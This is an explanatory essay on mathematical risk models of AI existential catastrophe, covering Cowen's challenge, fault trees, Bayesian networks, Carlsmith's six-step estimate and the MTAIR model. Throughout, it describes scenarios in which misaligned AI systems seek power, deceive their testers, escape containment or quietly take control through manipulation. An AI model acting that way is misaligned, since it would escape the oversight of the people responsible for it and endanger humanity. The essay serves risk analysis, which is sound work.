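# Mathematical models of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what counts as a model of the political steps

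## The demand for a mathematical model, and the tests it might have to pass

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one. In the scenario they describe most often, AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people permanently lose control of them. Most of this work argues in prose, but a smaller part uses mathematical models, which list the events that would have to happen, assign a probability to each and compute the result. People disagree about whether this counts as modelling the catastrophe, and about what such a model would have to contain.

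Much of the argument goes back to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode of 15 May 2023 in which Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, talked with the host, Russ Roberts. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks. Cowen said that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that in some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". By contrast, he said, COVID and climate change have many models, which critics can examine and judge and researchers then test against data. He invited people worried about AI to show their models so that everybody could discuss the assumptions. He complained that they instead wrote very long pieces online that list one argument after another and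 make people anxious.

The request also concerned policy. According to the podcast's summary, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. For Cowen, then, they should give the public a model, among other things, before asking for restrictions.

Joe Brenton turned the challenge into a market on Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers to questions. He asked whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an "actual mathematical model" of existential risk from AI. This criterion is clear enough to settle a bet, but it is a poor test of a model because it depends entirely on Cowen's judgment and doesn't specify what he would be looking for. A better test requires knowing what the parts of such a model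 are.

### A three-step pathway in numbers

A pathway is an ordered set of events that leads from a present condition to the catastrophe. For example, someone might believe that a developer will build an AI system that plans and acts better than people do, that the system will turn out to be misaligned (meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend), and that governments and firms will then permanently fail to contain it.

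To get a number out of it one needs three probabilities. The ones here are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(misaligned | built) × P(not contained | built and misaligned) = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

The upright bar means "given that", and a probability with such a condition is called a conditional probability. Leaving out the condition can make the result wrong. Governments might fail to contain AI accidents in general only one time in twenty, but fail one time in five against a capable system that hides its aims. Using the general figure, 0.05, instead of 0.2 as the last factor gives 0.9% rather than 3.6%.

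A model's structure is which events it includes and which depend on which. Its parameters are the numbers that go into it. Suppose we split the last step in two, with a 0.5 chance that a smaller, visible accident happens first and frightens governments into action. Containment fails with probability 0.05 if this happens and 0.35 if it doesn't. The average is 0.2, so the total is still 3.6%, but the extra branch lets a regulator estimate the effect of a law on incident reporting. If the law raised the chance of this early warning to 0.8, the probability of failure would drop to 0.11 and the total to just under 2%. Without the branch, the regulator could only guess at a new value for the 0.2.

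Nobody knows any of these parameters to one decimal place, so a serious modeller gives a range for each. The table shows example ranges, also invented, and how the answer changes when one parameter moves from its low to its high value while the other two stay at their central values.

| Step | Low | Centre | High | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System built | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8% to 5.4% |
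| Misaligned, given built | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2% to 6.0% |
| Not contained, given both | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.4% to 6.8% |

Moving the inputs about like this is sensitivity analysis. Here the last input matters most, because its range is so wide.

Suppose all three inputs are uncertain at once, and each takes its low or its high value with equal chance, independently of the others. The average of the eight possible combinations is again 3.6%, but six of them are below that average and the median is about 1%. The worst combination gives 17% and accounts for more than half of the average. Two people could therefore honestly summarize the same distribution as "about 1%", using the median, and "about 4%", using the mean.

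Eight combinations can be worked out by hand. With thirty inputs, each of which may lie anywhere in a range, a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the answer, stores it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The stored answers form the distribution. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the output but adds no knowledge about AI. The modeller also has to consider whether the inputs are correlated. If misalignment is likely in the same worlds where containment is hard, so that both inputs are high together or low together, the average rises from 3.6% to 5.8% even though the ranges are the same.

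The distinction between technical and non-technical steps also matters throughout the dispute. The outcome of a technical step depends mainly on how developers build AI systems and how those systems behave, while the outcome of a non-technical step depends mainly on decisions by people, firms, publics or governments. The first two steps of the example are mostly technical and the last is mostly non-technical, although real cases tend to be mixed. For instance, whether a misaligned system goes into use depends on what its developers can detect in testing and on how rushed they are.

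### The exchange of August 2023

Three months after the podcast, MTAIR appeared as a candidate. It is a probabilistic model of the pathway, with steps taken from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Brenton suggested in a comment under the announcement that it might drive his market to "yes" (*All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*). Samuel Dylan Martin's reply to him is still the clearest short defence of a mixed kind of model.

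Martin thought MTAIR plausibly is a model of how the world is supposed to end, because it goes through a series of causal steps and conditions each on the one before: a developer builds a system of the dangerous kind, the system is misaligned, it does damage once deployed, and nobody can undo the damage. He said the probabilities for the early steps could themselves come from detailed causal models. For a later step, such as whether a misaligned system could inflict a large disaster, one can list the ways it might happen, but estimating how likely they are requires a risk assessment with experts.

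Martin then argued that people already accept this division elsewhere. Nobody has a mathematical model of how likely the United States and China are to fight over Taiwan, so people run wargames and ask experts, or perhaps superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. The COVID models combined a straightforward SEIR model, which moves a population through the stages susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, with a more sociological part about how the public would respond. Physicists have equations for fission and fusion, but nobody has an equation that predicts whether Iran's leaders will decide to start building nuclear weapons. On this view, a fair version of Cowen's demand would call for explicit technical models for technical questions and other methods for sociological or political ones. Martin expected Cowen to accept that. He conceded that the model would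 be stronger if it spelled out separate scenarios for each step, such as damage through autonomous weapons or through economic disruption.

Another commenter thought that Martin had misread what an economist wants. This commenter guessed that Cowen has in mind a model that starts from the incentives of the AI laboratories, the AI systems themselves, and perhaps regulators, hackers and thieves, and works out what might go wrong and why. An economist who wants such a model would see "misaligned AI can cause catastrophes" as the hand-wavy claim that the model ought to explain, whereas MTAIR assigns it a probability.

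The defence asked whether Cowen would accept the judgement of experts on international relations and defence about the chance of a war with China, or would insist on mathematical models of how each side behaves. It argued that such models would clearly be the wrong tool, and that climate researchers likewise have no economic model of how governments would respond to waves of climate refugees, and consult experts instead. The reply was that economists distinguish models from survey results, and Cowen had not asked for survey results.

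Everyone in this exchange was guessing at what Cowen thought, which the way the bet was set up had encouraged. The point about surveys is right when somebody asks a hundred researchers for their probability of doom and reports the median, because that summarizes their opinions without using a model. It is wrong when the same researchers supply the value for one step in a stated structure, because the structure, rather than the researchers, determines what the value is conditional on, how it combines with the other values, and how much the answer changes if they are wrong.

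The critic's stronger point is that an expert's estimate doesn't change when incentives do. If a law doubles the penalty for reckless deployment, an estimate of 0.2 for containment failure stays at 0.2 until somebody goes back to the experts, whereas in a model of incentives the firm's behaviour changes with the penalty. That is a real advantage, but the modeller has to assume what firms want and how well they calculate. Martin's own COVID example is also inconclusive. He noted that much of the "behavioral science" in the pandemic turned out to be wrong, so the mixed model that people accepted was weakest in the part that relied on something other than equations.

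### What an economist and a risk analyst would accept

Behind the two sides stand two professional habits.

An economist usually expects a model to derive actors' behaviour from what they want, know and can do, and then expects it to be tested against data and reviewed by referees. Cowen mentioned testing against data in 2023, and in 2025 he argued that AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, should have been submitted to a journal. Many economists also distrust simulation itself. They want a result that can be proved on paper and regard a computer run as less than theory, so a Monte Carlo model starts at a disadvantage with them however good its inputs are.

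Two episodes show that Cowen expects a formal model to be backed by evidence from the world. Below the forum post about his challenge, a commenter described a small simulation he had built in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once the systems' skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. He sent it to Cowen, and by his account they agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. The model was explicit and anybody could run it, but there was no reason to think its curves resembled the world's. The other episode concerned economic growth, not catastrophe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Cowen why he did not buy the growth model of Chad Jones, a respected economist, in which population is the main input and a large enough increase produces explosive growth. Cowen answered that it was far too much a one-factor model and not very predictive,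 since the effective population of the world has grown a great deal while many fields have become less innovative.

A risk analyst works in a different tradition, probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers split an accident into events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. The analyst requires an explicit causal structure and a stated source for each input, whether a failure record, a physical calculation or the judgement of named specialists. Engineers use this method because they have to make decisions about accidents that have never happened, and they cannot wait for enough meltdowns to estimate the risk from their frequency.

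Both standards can be misapplied. The economist's standard, taken strictly, would rule out any model of an event that can occur only once and leaves nobody to record it. The risk analyst's standard would admit nearly any model if taken loosely. The three invented numbers above would pass because they have an explicit structure and are openly described as invented, even though they provide no information about AI.

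Some people also talked past each other about which part of the pathway needed a model. One participant in the online discussion was surprised that Cowen seemed not to know the existing quantitative work on AI, such as Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when transformative systems will arrive, Tom Davidson's model of how fast they would then improve, and Robin Hanson's models of automation. Someone answered that all of this work ends with a transformed economy and none of it gets as far as AI killing anyone. The defender replied with Carlsmith's steps and a simple piece of game theory, in which a powerful agent with the wrong goals maximises them at humanity's expense. But the game theory assumes the power and the wrong goals, which are most of what a sceptic doubts.

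### Implicit and explicit models

Cowen's challenge assumes that people without a model are in a weaker position than people with one. Defences of modelling usually begin with the claim that everyone already has a model. Epstein, who builds computer models of epidemics and societies, argued in his lecture *Why Model?* (2008) that anyone who makes a projection, or imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold, is already running an implicit model. Its assumptions are hidden, nobody has tested whether they are consistent, and nobody knows what follows from them or how they relate to data. Epstein liked to respond to people who asked whether he could validate his model by asking the same about their implicit one.

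An explicit model is written down, so others can replicate its results, calibrate it to past cases where data exist, and vary its parameters over wide ranges to find which uncertainties matter and at what thresholds the outcome flips. Epstein added that policy decisions still require judgement, but that an explicit model makes this judgement more disciplined.

This applies to both sides of the AI dispute. People who say that misaligned AI will probably kill everyone and people who say that it will be fine both have implicit models, with different probabilities of catastrophe. Both sides have the same duty to write their models down, but Cowen demanded this only of those worried about AI.

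Epstein also helps with the hardest part of the demand, that a model be "tested against data". He listed sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including to explain, to guide data collection, to bracket outcomes within plausible ranges and to show where the core uncertainties lie. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but doesn't predict when the next one will come. Theory also often comes before data. Physicists looked for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied them. Some very simple models are useful even though they are wrong in detail. The Kermack–McKendrick equations for epidemics, for instance, capture the threshold above which an infection spreads and the idea of herd immunity.

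How a model should be judged therefore depends on its purpose. A claim that the probability of catastrophe is 3.6% is a prediction and needs the kind of support that predictions need. If a modeller claims instead that early warnings matter more than the speed of AI progress, that is a claim about structure, and it might hold even if every number in the model were off by a factor of three. Modellers may be tempted to switch between the two, publishing a headline probability and then, when critics attack it, saying that the model was only meant to organise the discussion. Epstein's list does not justify this, because he wanted modellers to hold that all scientific knowledge is open to revision and falsifiable in principle, meaning that one can say what observation would show it to be false.

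### Is it too early, or the wrong kind of question?

One commenter on the forum post rejected Cowen's demand for a model, arguing that any mathematical modelling at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous in his Nobel lecture. The commenter considered the technological paths radically uncertain: nobody knows whether they lead to human-level AI, what preferences such a system would start with, or how those would change. In the commenter's view, equations based on almost nothing would be worse than nothing, and even more sterile than the quarrel over whether the chance of doom is 1%, 10% or 99%. The commenter thought people should explore the technology and make researchers alert to the risks.

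The warning about false precision is fair. In the invented example, the answers ran from 0.06% to 17%, and a newspaper would have printed only "3.6%". But the advice to keep exploring the technology also rests on a model, which assumes that exploration is not itself the dangerous step and that researchers will notice trouble in time to stop. Those assumptions may be right, but they could be written down as two steps in a pathway, with conditional probabilities that people could dispute. A modeller can also represent radical uncertainty about an input as a range from nearly zero to nearly one. If the output then ranges from negligible to overwhelming, that is worth knowing, because it undermines confident claims in either direction.

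Cowen has used a version of the uncertainty argument himself. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes him as arguing that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the futures that AI opens. He considers existential risk a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concludes that society should go ahead with AI. The essay objects that this moves from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" without justifying the step.

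The essay considers three ways of filling the gap. The first is to estimate the chance of extinction from the base rate of things that kill humanity, which might be very low. That rate depends on which cases one counts. It is near 0% for a hundred major inventions that did not wipe out humanity, and near 100% for a dozen cases in which a more intelligent hominid species replaced its predecessor. The second is to treat extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and give it a 1% chance, but this assumes that all hundred are equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more outcomes. The third is to assume the chance is zero until someone proves otherwise. The essay recalls that some doctors reasoned this way early in 2020 when they told people not to worry about the new coronavirus passing between humans.

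These replies count against the complacent conclusion. The essay's own rule of assigning 50% under total ignorance is less convincing. It has the same problem as the hundred scenarios, since three mutually exclusive statements cannot each have a probability of 50%. The author actually puts the probability of extinction at 33%, and he says that this figure comes from having thought about the question a lot, which means that it comes from an implicit model.

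Cowen's two positions are in some tension. If nobody can foresee these futures, nobody can build a model of them that passes a test against data, so he is asking for something he believes impossible. One can reconcile the positions by reading the challenge as a rule about the burden of proof: those who want restrictions must supply a model, and if no such model can be built, there should be no restrictions. That is a coherent view about policy, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

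Another commenter attacked the demand from the opposite side. The commenter imagined someone ten million years ago asking for an "actual mathematical model", one that can be tested against data, to support the claim that the descendants of chimpanzees may threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The commenter treats this threat as real, but the two animals lived on different continents, a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend of chimpanzees killing slightly more sloths each century to extrapolate. Supporting the claim would have required speculative stories, such as one in which the chimpanzees' descendants invent weapons, and these are not the sort of model that Cowen seems to want.

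This argument shows that a danger can exist without a data-tested model of it. It is a weaker guide to what anyone should believe, because its author chose the example knowing how it ended. An observer ten million years ago could have told equally vivid stories about thousands of other pairs of species, and nearly all would have been wrong. The observer had no way to tell which stories were right, and people hope a model can provide one.

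A third participant found a place where mathematics might provide it. Much of the worry about AI depends on recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. The commenter compared two examples. In the computer game Factorio, machines mine the ore from which the player makes more machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover every ore patch. A compiler, a program that turns source code into efficient executable code, can be set to compile itself repeatedly, searching harder for optimisations each time. Every round should yield a slightly better compiler, which should find slightly better improvements, yet nobody expects runaway improvement. The same verbal description fits both cases, but they differ in the shape of the curve that relates resources invested to improvement gained. The commenter offered $300 for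 an explicit model of that curve. A measurement could show that a proposed curve is wrong, whereas people could argue in prose for another twenty years without settling whether AI research is more like the mines or the compiler.

### What Cowen has said in 2026

In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) moved part of the argument from models to markets by challenging people worried about AI to buy put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. He suggested spending five or ten thousand dollars a year on options that pay out only in a severe crash, and otherwise holding ordinary investments. He wrote that so few of them do this perhaps because, deep down, they sense it "really won't be that bad". He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most probably boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone; betting against the market is a terrible idea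 in the first case and pointless in the second.

Yglesias (2026) defended much the same position in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. The people he knows who worry about AI safety have mostly given him bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it carries a non-trivial chance of extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor.

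Cowen replies to Chivers that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through intermediate points of great worry, when a holder of the puts could cash in well before the end. This is a claim about the pathways to catastrophe. Whether the puts are a good buy depends on how likely markets are to crash visibly before the catastrophe, if one is coming, and on whether a boom has by then raised prices so far that even a crash leaves them above the level at which the puts pay out. Someone who expects a sudden takeover during a boom can rationally decline the trade and still be very worried. Nobody can say how common that case is without setting out the pathways. Even if Cowen is right that the worriers don't act on their beliefs, that is evidence about their sincerity or their grasp of finance, but hardly any about what AI systems will do.

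Cowen's February interview on EconTalk (2026) bears more directly on the political steps. He told Roberts that his biggest worry was that AI would change governance in ways that are hard to predict, and that "we have worse political models than economic models in general". He listed the price system and comparative advantage among the tools of economics. For politics he mentioned the median voter theorem, which says roughly that parties converge on what the voter in the middle wants, but he added that nobody knows what the median voter wants on AI. Although he was talking about bad government and a weaker economy and didn't mention extinction, his view is close to Martin's premise. If the discipline has no good models of politics, then someone who demands equations for the political steps wants what Cowen himself says is in short supply.

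He does not dismiss large effects from AI. According to a Cato Institute podcast, he signed a 2026 statement by economists, AI researchers and industry figures that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand the economic effects. The podcast's guest, the economist John Cochrane, criticised the statement and said that economists are "terrible at understanding completely new technologies". As an example, he cited research on what climate change will do to the economy a century from now, which he called extraordinarily low in quality. This complicates Cowen's 2023 comparison, which held up climate as a field with models one can look at. Cochrane was criticising the economic estimates, not the physics, so even in climate research the quality of the modelling may drop at about the point where it has to account for human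 behaviour.

In a summer column for The Free Press, Cowen wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. He wrote that its exact speed will vary with economic and political circumstances but will depend on the logic of the technology more than on anything else. Epstein would recognise this as an implicit model in which the technical steps matter most and the political steps adjust the timing.

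### Six tests

One can draw from these disagreements a list of tests that favours neither the economists nor the risk analysts. The list leaves out the requirement that a model derive each actor's behaviour from incentives, because that is where the two professions differ. A model can pass a test in part, and it can pass for its technical steps but fail for its political ones.

1. The builder sets out the structure explicitly. A reader can point to each event and to everything it depends on. A step such as "the system causes a disaster" meets this in form, but the coarser the step, the more of the explanation it hides, which is what the critic of MTAIR meant by hand-waving.

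2. The builder states every input and says where it came from. An expert's judgement is an acceptable source if the reader learns whose it was, what question the expert answered and what the expert took as given. So is an assumption about what a firm wants, on the same terms.

3. The output follows from the structure and the inputs. Somebody else who takes the same inputs gets the same answer, and nobody adjusts the result afterwards because it looks too high or too low. Long essays fail here most often, since two careful readers can accept every paragraph and come away with different probabilities.

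4. The builder reports a sensitivity analysis. It should cover the structure as well as the numbers: what happens if inputs move together, if there is a second route to the same end, or if an early warning changes how governments behave. A single probability with no range fails.

5. Data could show some part of the model to be wrong. Nobody will ever have a data set of ended worlds, so the test has to fall on the intermediate steps, on things like the rate at which AI systems improve, how often they deceive their overseers under test, or how firms respond after an accident. The builder should name in advance the observations that would force a change, and go back to check.

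6. People with no stake in the answer have examined it. A journal's referees are the usual way to arrange this, and it can also happen in public if critics get the model itself, with its code and its inputs, and the builder corrects what they find. Praise from people who already shared the conclusion does not count, and neither does dismissal by people who never opened the file.

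## Laying out the pathway as a causal structure

Anyone who sets out a model's structure explicitly has to choose a form for it. Each form makes some relationships between events easy to write down and leaves others out, so the choice can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the numbers.

### The available forms

The simplest form is a chain of conditional probabilities, like the three-step example. Multiplying them is valid however the events cause one another, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. But the product is only the probability that all of these events happen, so it leaves out any other route to the same outcome.

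A fault tree can include other routes. It starts from the outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works back through logic gates to the events that could cause it. An AND gate needs every event below it to occur, while an OR gate needs only one. Suppose people could permanently lose control in two ways. In one, a developer deploys a misaligned system (0.18, from the 0.6 and 0.3 used before) and containment fails (0.2). In the other, firms and governments gradually hand their important decisions to AI systems (0.3), and people lose every realistic means of taking those decisions back (0.1). Each pair sits under an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the two pairs:

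Sudden route = 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036

Gradual route = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

Either route = 1 − (1 − 0.036) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.065

The last line assumes that the routes are independent. If they never coincided, the total would be 6.6%, and if the gradual route occurred only alongside the sudden one, the total would be 3.6%. Analysts also use such a tree to find its minimal cut sets, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. This tree has two, and better containment blocks only one of them.

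In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a separate, gradual route in which delegation erodes human agency until nobody can restore it, without any acute disaster. They also reject a universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because the factors that matter vary by route.

Fault trees require the modeller to know the possible failures in advance. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this a poor fit for AI systems, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A basic fault tree also ignores the order of events.

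An event tree shows events in the order they happen. It starts from one initiating event and splits wherever a safeguard or an operator may succeed or fail. For example, if a developer deploys a misaligned system, monitoring may or may not detect it, and the operators may or may not then shut it down. The branches end in outcomes ranging from a harmless scare to a catastrophe, so the tree can show partial recovery. But each tree covers only one starting point, and every yes-or-no question can double the number of branches, so ten questions can produce 1,024 endings.

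A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' states. One cause can have several effects, and evidence about one effect changes the probability of the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance of intense commercial competition, which raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 50% and the chance of failed containment from 5% to 35%. The overall probabilities of misalignment and failed containment are then 30% and 20%, as before. If testers discover that a system is misaligned, the probability that competition is intense rises from 50% to 83%. The probability of failed containment therefore rises from 20% to 30%, although nobody has learned anything about containment directly.

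The tables are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities, and experts struggle to give good ones. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so the modeller has to copy the variables for each year to show that an accident may lead to a law that prevents the next accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests other kinds of network model for feedback loops.

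*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favors Bayesian networks over fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation because Bayesian networks can use ranges instead of single values and don't need a record of past catastrophes. Both are also true of fault trees. Bayesian networks have a clearer advantage in handling shared causes and new evidence.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes, whose values somebody chooses. A government can set the node "require incident reporting" to yes and see the effect, but the diagram doesn't predict whether the government will actually require reporting.

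### From a tree without numbers to a chain with them

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined a fault tree with an influence diagram in a model called ASI-PATH. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The fault tree's top event is a major global catastrophe caused by ASI, such as human extinction.

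Six conditions must all hold for the top event to occur. Three give the system its power: superintelligence must be reachable through recursive self-improvement, somebody must build a "seed" AI that can start the process, and containment must fail. The other three lead it to use that power destructively: human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the system does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, the first three conditions would be enough.

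The tree also branches on whether the seed AI has a new design or copies a whole human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning, translation and simulation to all succeed. Attempts to make the AI's goals safe may rely on mathematical proof, on training the system while it improves, or on something else. Each of these three approaches can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the program has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during the improvement, which makes 30 separate points of failure.

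The probability that containment fails can depend heavily on whether a gate is OR or AND. The paper's text first says containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. It then restates the condition as a system taking off *and* not being contained. If each safeguard failed half the time, independently, the probability of failure would be 75% with the OR gate and 25% with the AND gate. The second version makes more sense, since a contained superintelligence has not gained control, but a reader can catch the discrepancy only because the structure is written down.

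Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum deliberately left the type of gate undecided. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else. Nobody knew whether one working measure would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure fails with probability 0.3, independently. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a probability below 1%. If all four are necessary, safety fails when at least one fails, which has a probability of 76%. Settling which gate is right therefore matters far more than refining the 0.3.

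ASI-PATH has five decision nodes that represent interventions. Boards could review risky research, and funders could encourage safety research. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slowly improving AI. Developers could build confinement into a system or use other AIs to restrain it. Arrows run from these decisions to the failures they might prevent, but the model has no numbers. Barrett and Baum used only true-or-false variables and left quantification for later work because they thought doing it rigorously needed much more research.

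Carlsmith (2021) used a simpler structure to estimate the probability that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument concerns "APS" systems, which make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Each percentage below is conditional on the steps above it.

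| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Technology |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Technology and demand |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Mostly technology |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Technology and human decisions |
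| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Technology and human response |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A value judgement |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress and on investigations by his colleagues. For the second, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but allowed that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. He gave the third step only 40% because he thought developers might be able to train out most power-seeking, and because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system actively deceived its testers. For the fourth, he weighed the strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes against the number of developers and the weak prospects for international coordination. He gave the fifth step only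 40% because he thought humanity might well recover from a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He said he had not thought much about the last step.

Carlsmith called the numbers unstable and subjective. When he used low and high values for every step, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. Setting the first step to 100% would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more worried about at least one later step, or about routes outside the argument.

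### Adding uncertainty, and letting people react

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project began in 2021 with a qualitative map of how the main disputed hypotheses about advanced AI depend on one another. The map did not produce a probability. For the 2023 version, the team built Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and running influence diagrams. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the resulting model, which has about 150 objects and runs in a web browser. Users set six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's steps, or select the estimates of the researchers who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy.

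The core calculation still multiplies six probabilities. Experts in this field disagree extremely, and one may give 15% to a step where another gives 80%. The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe is 9.15%, and a few have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. To account for this disagreement, the model can fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step and run a Monte Carlo simulation. With one choice of settings, 10% of the resulting distribution lies above a 17% risk and 5% lies above 27%. In another example, the median risk is about 1%, and 10% of the distribution lies above 15%.

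When the team started from Carlsmith's own numbers and made each less certain, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. It looks as if ignorance makes the world safer. But the mean hardly moved, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y), where the covariance is zero if x and y are independent.

The small decline that remained came from holding each input's median fixed instead of its mean. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean risk. A modeller who reports only the median risk can lower the headline figure by stating more uncertainty about the inputs.

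The other addition accounts for how far users trust such detailed arguments. Users weight general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom and the fate of species that met a more intelligent competitor, and the model averages these with the product of the six steps' probabilities. This may correct for overconfidence, but it adds no new route to catastrophe.

One such gap came up at a workshop on the model. According to a comment under *A Model-based Approach*, participants found "$1T damage" an unnatural intermediate stage for some takeover scenarios. A system that people believe to be aligned might be given more and more authority and acquire resources legally. Another might carry out a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither would have to cause a trillion dollars of damage along the way. It was also unclear whether spending on defence should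 count towards the total. Carlsmith's fourth step could therefore be false in a world where humanity still loses control, and his product of probabilities leaves that world out. He had suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his steps, which he admitted was unprincipled.

The participants also had trouble with the third step, because alignment can be hard in general while some careful developers still achieve it. The fourth estimate then has to average over very different worlds: one where aligned systems already help with defence, one where early accidents have led to strong regulation, one where a misaligned system improves too fast for anyone to respond, and one where progress is slow but every system is misaligned. Several participants wanted to split the third step into two questions, how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to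 build aligned ones.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (TD_Pilditch, 2022) represents the chain as a Bayesian network of eleven propositions. TD_Pilditch (a username) models complex inference and says he is not an expert on AI. He borrows part of the structure from murder trials. To cause a catastrophe, the AI needs means (enough power), motive (misaligned goals) and opportunity (the ability to escape control). It also has to exist, and people need an incentive to build and deploy it.

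The dependence between the parts can be followed by hand with his central values for 2070. Given a workable design, the surrounding system is vulnerable enough for a catastrophe with probability 0.2. The people deploying the AI misunderstand that system with probability 0.4. If they do, misaligned goals and escape from control each have a probability of 0.8; otherwise each has 0.6. So:

P(misaligned and beyond control) = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.472

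Multiplying by 0.2 gives means, motive and opportunity together in about 9% of cases. If people cannot recognise the AI's dangerous features, which has a probability of 0.5, the incentive stays at 80%. If they can see that the AI is both misaligned and uncontrollable, the incentive drops to 1%. With these values, more than nine-tenths of the final risk comes from cases where the danger is hidden. Carlsmith discussed the same mechanism in prose, but his six percentages do not show it.

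TD_Pilditch drew 10,000 samples around the central values for each year and got a 5.32% probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 (standard deviation 3.42 percentage points), rising to 11.22% by 2100 (standard deviation 6.86). Both figures assume that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070 and would be about 8% if it assumed that somebody could, so its closeness to the 5.32% is a coincidence. TD_Pilditch took some of his 2070 values from other people's analyses, supplied the rest himself, and let the trends continue after that date, so the rise by 2100 comes largely from extrapolation.

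### Does a long chain understate the risk?

Many people in the field distrust multiplying the probabilities of the steps together. Carlsmith acknowledged the main complaints, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had grouped under the name "Multiple Stage Fallacy". One is that people dislike giving very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the answer. Someone who never goes above 80% will end up with at most 26% after six steps and 11% after ten, whatever the subject. Another is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment is probably hard and governments probably respond badly, and the estimate for the next step should reflect that.

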